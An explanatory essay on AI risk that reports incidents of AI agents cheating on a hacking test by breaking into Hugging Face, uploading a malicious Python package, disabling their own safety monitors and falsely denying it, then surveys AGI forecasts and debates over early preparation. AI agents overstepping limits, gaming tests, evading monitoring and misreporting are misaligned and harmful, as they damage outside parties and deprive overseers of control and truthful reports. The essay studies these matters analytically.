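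The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of them correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test would also check how they had found it, and in many cases this led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. A student who already had the answers to an exam would be unlikely to spend days breaking into another school to make their workings more convincing.

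Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting login details, access and information that might help the group. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, though on a small scale. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another agent recognised that attacking an outside company wasn't part of its job and paused, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

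The agents planned better than the sceptics' reply allows. They divided up the work and kept a many-step operation going for days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. The agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and misunderstood the test they were trying to pass. Both their skill at hacking and their poor judgement about when to stop harmed the people at Hugging Face.

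Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, described all four. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped once it realised that they were real.

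Claude Mythos 5's case was the most serious. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. When the model needed a phone number, it tried and failed to find money for one, then found a free way to proceed without it. Having no hands or money slowed the model down, but it still got into a security company's database.

In October, OpenAI reported two cases from everyday coding work. An agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages, which had been given for a search of the workplace chat. Another agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitor to match a reference version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't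 removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

### Whether the agents did as people asked

LeCun blames the incidents on the people who built the test environments. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers the incidents "totally preventable". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly treats the July Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of containment.

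If LeCun is right, the incidents should stop once companies seal their test environments. Agents should also obey a clear prohibition, and equally capable models should behave similarly in the same leaky environment.

Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that OpenAI's model also took unauthorised actions in the British tests. OpenAI's October agents weren't in a hacking test.

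Prohibitions help, but less than LeCun's reading implies. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, models cheated 33.0% of the time, for instance by looking up published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the banned methods and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Clear instructions therefore prevented about three-quarters of the cheating, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

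Anthropic tested different models in the same leaky environment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In other tests, with ordinary coding tasks, the share of runs in which a model tried to get out of its sandbox ranged from 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the newer of the two, so its 0% rate was presumably not due to a lack of skill. How a developer trains a model clearly matters, as does the quality of the sandbox.

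Even if LeCun were completely right that the agents did as they were asked, that wouldn't be very comforting, because Russell fears that a machine will do exactly what people ask and cause damage they forgot to rule out. On this reading, LeCun and Russell disagree about whether engineers can always build an environment good enough to make up for a careless request. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

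Anthropic first leaned towards LeCun's view. In July it thought that its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it judged instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

The company had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after editing the evidence. When the edits made the target look more real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of Mythos 5 that weren't working on the task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. During the incident, the model had sometimes noted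 that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. The machine in Russell's example would have treated the same uncertainty as a reason to stop and ask.

If Anthropic's reading is correct, such behaviour should vary with training, appear outside hacking, and be most likely when a task is impossible to do honestly. The coding tests support this, as does another simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that a habit of small-scale cheating can lead to worse behaviour, though the simulated attack was much easier than the real one.

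Anthropic is judging its own products here, and it hasn't found a root cause. The evaluator METR is investigating the incidents independently. It is also unclear how well the simulations predict real behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that is reckless in a simulation it recognises may be harmless elsewhere, but Mythos 5 showed that models can misjudge whether their surroundings are simulated.

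OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for its October cases. One possibility is what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an instruction too zealously. The other is a tendency to evade monitoring. The two can look identical in a single case but should produce different patterns across many. An overzealous agent trying to make a program match its reference version should remove a monitor about as readily as a spare menu or an old logo, and should stop once told that monitoring is off limits. An agent that tends to evade monitoring should remove monitors more often than other parts, especially when it has something to hide.

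The false denial fits the second explanation better, because a merely overzealous agent has no obvious reason to lie. But it isn't strong evidence, since models also give false accounts of their work in other situations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British test cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

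### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan opened to the public on December 1, measures how often 20 models cheat in more ordinary work. Each model works through 25 scenarios several times, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the model should have respected. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

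| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Encouragingly, some of the most capable models cheated least, so misbehaviour doesn't necessarily increase with ability. The difference in cheating rates between Google's own models also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a low rate doesn't guarantee a low risk, because a model that cheats a tenth as often as another but does a hundred times as much damage each time is ten times as harmful on average.

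The tracker covers released models, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and ran without many of the protections that customers get. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into its infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This supports LeCun's emphasis on system design. It also means that a good score for a public product is weak evidence about how a laboratory's internal models behave.

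Tests of single agents may also underestimate what groups of them will do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. People copy each other too, but they don't all learn their habits from exactly the same training, as agents based on the same model do.

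In the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Anthropic's experiment with the model it trained to cheat gives this view some support. But people who steal office supplies don't usually go on to commit serious crimes, and some of the agents in July refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers can test the hypothesis that small cheats lead to large ones, which may hold for some models and not others.

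### Present harm and existential risk

The incidents are solid evidence that AI agents already cause harm. Agents broke into real companies, copied private data and, in one case, deleted records. Everyday misbehaviour is much more common and mostly trivial. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports from users, and an AI model rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that wiped their files than one that did its job, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave.

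These incidents are much weaker evidence of existential risk. OpenAI responded to the July attack by stopping test runs and quarantining the research model, and an existential catastrophe would require such measures to fail permanently. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they did. Hinton says that OpenAI's agents conspired to deceive researchers, which is more worrying, but they were still trying to pass a test.

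Joseph Carlsmith's six factors help separate the two kinds of evidence. The incidents bear most directly on his third claim, that building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but are still attractive to use. If the incidents persuaded someone to raise the probability of this claim from his 40% to 60%, and they kept his other original figures, the total risk would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. But the incidents also served as a warning while the damage was small, and OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its security afterwards. If the same person therefore lowered the chance that serious damage would grow into permanent disempowerment from 40% to 30%, the total would fall back to 5.8%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone could take the incidents very seriously and hardly change their estimate of existential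 risk.

The size of the second adjustment depends on whether people learn from warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security problem in early July didn't know the board existed. Engineers accidentally wiped it while rebuilding the system, and agents in the restarted tests had built a new one by July 8. In late September, according to Ma, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it added extra safeguards.

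## How predictions about human-level AI have fared

If human-level AI is decades away, people will have longer to learn from such warnings than if it is due next year. Both sides have predicted when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s, so there is a record to check.

### The early optimists

Several early predictions about AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of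 an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

The field's often-quoted founders gave early dates for human-level AI, but most of their colleagues didn't. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results: 17% said twenty years, 19% said fifty and 25% said more than fifty. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence,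 and another 41% answered "never".

### What the sceptics predicted

In January 2016 Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* that machines able to learn, imagine and reason like people were "many years and fundamental discoveries away". He gave no date, which makes the prediction hard to disprove. Nearly eleven years have passed since then, and one important discovery came only 17 months after he wrote, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. George also expected developers to share and celebrate each step towards human-level AI rather than hide it. Companies do celebrate their releases, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one.

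In 2022, after DeepMind built Gato, a system that could handle many kinds of task, one of the company's executives said "the game is over". Gary Marcus replied in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that human-level AI was "likely decades away". He was right about Gato, and his forecast of decades can't be judged yet unless AGI has already arrived. But the faults he cited can be checked. When asked for a horse riding an astronaut, Google's image generator drew astronauts riding horses. Another generator confused a red cube on a blue cube with a blue cube on a red one, and GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic. Developers have since fixed all of these faults, and four years after the article, models were proving famous theorems.

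Marcus also expected a "winter of deflated expectations", in which investment would dry up if AI stayed unreliable. AI did stay unreliable in some ways, but investment continued. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $20 billion by the end of 2025 and its valuation at $500 billion that October.

Marcus has been more accurate about what AI needed than about how long it would take. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI would need explicit, symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds them, though he adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is. He deserves some credit, but in 2022 he had treated such missing abilities as a reason to expect a long wait, and what machines can't do today is very weak evidence of how long they will be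 unable to do it.

Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record of anyone in the debate. On January 1, 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He has never changed their wording. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, they "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Here are some of them, with his verdicts up to mid-2026:

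| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in general use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2025 or later | None yet |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | None yet |
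| Driverless taxis in 50 large US cities | 2028 or later | Five cities in 2025 |
| An AI with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 or later | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | 2048 or later | Open |

The first of these predictions is his most impressive, because he also said that somebody would already have published the key work by 2018. He admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the year. One could also object that LLMs are a form of deep learning, so they can hardly be what came after it.

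The scoring favors Brooks more than it appears to. Most predictions in the table have the form "no earlier than" some year, so they fail only if the event happens before then. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2028" beside every item would have an excellent record so far. Brooks notices this oddity himself in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but still expects to mark them as not wrong.

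Brooks also judges the hard cases himself. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" when a company appears to deliver something but has quietly changed what it promised. Waymo's driverless taxis get help from remote staff, and from gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the taxis encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some taxis blocked junctions. Brooks seems right to withhold full credit. But nearly all his AI predictions concern robots and continuous awareness, where progress has been slow, and he made none in 2018 about proving theorems or writing software.

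### Dates that came too soon

Late in 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports this prediction along with one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Amodei's forecast has a year left, but Musk's deadline has passed. In autumn 2025, the best AI agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

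Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have been much more open about the errors in their scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 they graded its first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For example, they had expected the best model to score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast.

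Their own forecasts have since moved back and forth. They use the term "automated coder" for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was 2029, meaning he thought it equally likely to come earlier or later. By April his median was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he now thought an automated coder needed to manage tasks that take a person one year instead of three. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from task length had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any length would.

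The forecasts moved again in November. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of their original scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

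METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the 1.7 estimate could be well off. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's own model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November at less than 4%. Lifland and his colleagues report this and discuss what went wrong, which is admirable, but a model that has just been so far off can't support much confidence in 2027.

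Several other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Most of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

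François Chollet's change of mind is more telling, because he had been sceptical of LLMs. In 2024 he said the industry's focus on them had delayed AGI by five to ten years. After Astra's results on his games in September 2026, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

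### What the experts say when asked

Surveys avoid relying on whoever makes the boldest forecast. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 549 people when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The average year for the 50% chance was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise an average much more than a median.

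AI Impacts, a research group, ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It used a stricter standard, under which unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2060. A year later, in a survey of 2,778 people from twice as many conferences, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

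The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

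| Survey | What respondents dated | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | about 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

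Comparing the last date with the others requires adjusting it for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the adjusted date is roughly 2057.

In a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports this figure, though its headline doesn't match Kokotajlo's own posts. The survey question was about method, not dates, so the result doesn't mean that AGI is far off, although people often quote it that way. A researcher could think that scaling will fail and that somebody will find the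 missing idea next year. It is also unclear what would prove these researchers wrong. Astra is an LLM with a great deal of added reasoning training and software, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as scaling current approaches.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents also gave an average chance of 18% that the long-run result of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AlexChalk (2025) recalls in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was about 5%. The gap between these figures exaggerates the difference in opinion, because one is an average and the other a median. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the average is about 11% and the median is 2%.

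Between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The median estimate was 5% among respondents asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% among those asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

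Wording can matter far more than that. In another 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when respondents had to answer with a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they had to answer in the form "1 in so many". Most people evidently don't already have an estimate in mind, and they make one up to suit the question.

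For these reasons, the 5% is a poor measure of the risk, but it is decent evidence that a large share of AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of extinction. A newer survey, covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

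### Why the dates are weak

The definition of human-level AI keeps changing. Simon's machine could do any work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. Some claims have no test. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Greg Brockman's "AGI era" is a historical claim, which may become obvious only in retrospect. People also use "timelines" for events that could be years apart. Mowshowitz finds that they may mean the date of a particular capability, of its effects on the world, of the point after which humans can no longer change course, or of everyone's death.

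Even when the definition is fixed, the framing of a question can lead experts to give very different dates. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

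It also warns that the people who answer may be unusually optimistic about the field's potential. Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that about 68% of the replies came from people who had attended conferences run by Müller and Bostrom. Respondents from the conferences on AGI put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek professional association. Counting only the last two groups lowers the survey's average from 18% to about 7%. People who answer questions about AGI also probably think it worth discussing.

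The third weakness is that nobody is good at predicting technology decades ahead. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, argues that growth usually follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that people who argue over the right curve are assuming, without showing it, that the history of technology follows one.

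Human-level AI is especially hard to predict if it still needs a new idea, as George and Marcus thought. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a discovery in any detail without already having made it. That is why Brooks could foresee that something big would arrive but not what it would be.

Forecasts that look about a year ahead are more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Most of the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2040 and feared the consequences, so they had good reason to watch the field closely. Even so, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

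Careful experts have also underestimated AI progress over short periods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. In 2025, a quarter of the experts had given no more than a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, had a proof by November 2026.

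### What a poor record justifies

It is tempting to conclude from sixty years of missed dates that human-level AI must still be far away. But the missed dates mostly show that the forecasters couldn't tell, which is a reason for uncertainty in both directions. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes the point. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is

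*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research began as a field in 1956, 70 years ago, so the formula gives a 10 / 81 chance, or about 12%, of human-level AI in the next ten years. That is not small, even though the formula counts every year since 1956 as a failure and ignores every advance. Anyone who wants to put the chance near zero needs evidence beyond the old missed dates that the remaining problems are hard.

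The sceptics' recent mistakes don't prove that AGI is about to arrive. Since 2022, AI has often progressed in mathematics and software sooner than experts forecast, while robots and driverless cars have progressed later than forecast, even when the forecast came from a sceptic like Brooks. So it seems reasonable to expect AI to take over work at a computer somewhat sooner than the surveys suggest, and housework later. No one's forecasts have been nearly precise enough to justify naming a single year for AGI, such as 2027 or 2050.

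A missed date also does not refute an argument about danger. Bostrom's claim that power helps with almost any goal contains no date, and timing affects only one of the six factors in Carlsmith's estimate. The forecasting record most weakens positions that depend on a date. Saying "It is decades away, so we can leave it for now" requires a reliable forecast, and so does making a demand that makes sense only if superintelligence comes next year. Mowshowitz, who takes 2027 seriously, thinks a good plan can't assume more time than that, but also needs a fallback in case the crucial events take longer.

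## Whether worrying early is useful or harmful

Preparing for superintelligence takes money and talent that could go to other work. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, thought it was far too soon to start. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He made the same comparison on Quora, adding "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" (*Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*).

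### Mars and the asteroid

Ng thought AI that could turn evil was hundreds or even thousands of years away. He said he didn't know how anyone could work productively on the problem so far in advance.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that work on the risks should start early even if superintelligent AI is far off. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading, because no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe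 there.

Ng's "hundreds of years" looks much too long now that surveyed experts give roughly even odds of human-level AI by the middle of this century. His doubt that people could work productively on the problem was more reasonable. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its size, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. But in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like, and some early researchers imagined that programmers would type a goal into its code.

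Some early work did identify a real problem, though. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started working on AI's risks in 2016. A paper he co-wrote that year described "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Russell could cite this as evidence that preparation takes a long time. Ng could answer that researchers made little progress until they had capable models to experiment on.

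The two men may disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Fortune (2016) quotes Ng as saying he didn't object to people starting committees to study killer robots, but didn't want to be on one. He worried more about jobs. A committee costs little, but the dispute becomes harder to settle when the proposed measures are expensive.

### When it pays to start early

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units if it struck an unprepared world. Preparing for it takes ten years, costs 20 units and prevents all the damage. The danger has a 5% chance of being real, and if it is, an unmistakable warning will come four years before the disaster.

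Starting now costs 20 whatever happens. Someone who waits for the warning pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, there is time for only four-tenths of the work. That costs 8 and, if partial preparation gives proportional protection, leaves 600 of damage. The average cost of waiting is

0.05 × (600 + 8) = 30.4

so it is cheaper to start now. The table changes one assumption at a time.

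| Change to the assumptions | Start now | Wait for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30.4 |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 20 | 6.1 |
| The warning comes eight years ahead | 20 | 10.8 |
| Preparation takes twenty years | 20 | 40.2 |
| Starting early doubles the cost | 40 | 30.4 |

The last row represents Ng's doubt that early work can be productive. If half of that work turns out to concern the wrong kind of machine, waiting can be better even when the danger is real.

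People who disagree about AI would estimate these numbers very differently. Rodney Brooks expects plenty of warning from a long series of machines that are first grumpy and then belligerent, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect no usable warning. On preparation, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If Amodei is right, preparation time includes the years it takes to pass a law.

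The size of the disaster matters too. If the loss would be a million units instead of a thousand, starting now is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is only 1 in 30,000. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That rule is sound for deciding what to study but dangerous for deciding what to do, because anyone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster, and the measure may itself carry a small risk of disaster.

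Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell replies that nobody thinks nuclear safety engineers are against electricity. He adds that accidents also destroy benefits. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl accident. But too much fear of nuclear power also does harm. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

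### The charge of hype

Some critics think talk of general AI does harm today, however far off the danger is. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that AGI is a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. They call AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. When someone talks about the promise or threat of AGI, Hanna and Bender advise asking which social problems the speaker wants to paper over and whether the speaker helped cause them.

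This is a good question to ask Schmidt, but most of Hanna and Bender's examples concern the promise of AGI. They say such promises helped motivate a House bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Someone who feared AGI would have good reason to oppose that bill. Hanna and Bender's charge is therefore stronger against people who promote AGI than against people who fear it, though a few executives, such as Sam Altman, do both.

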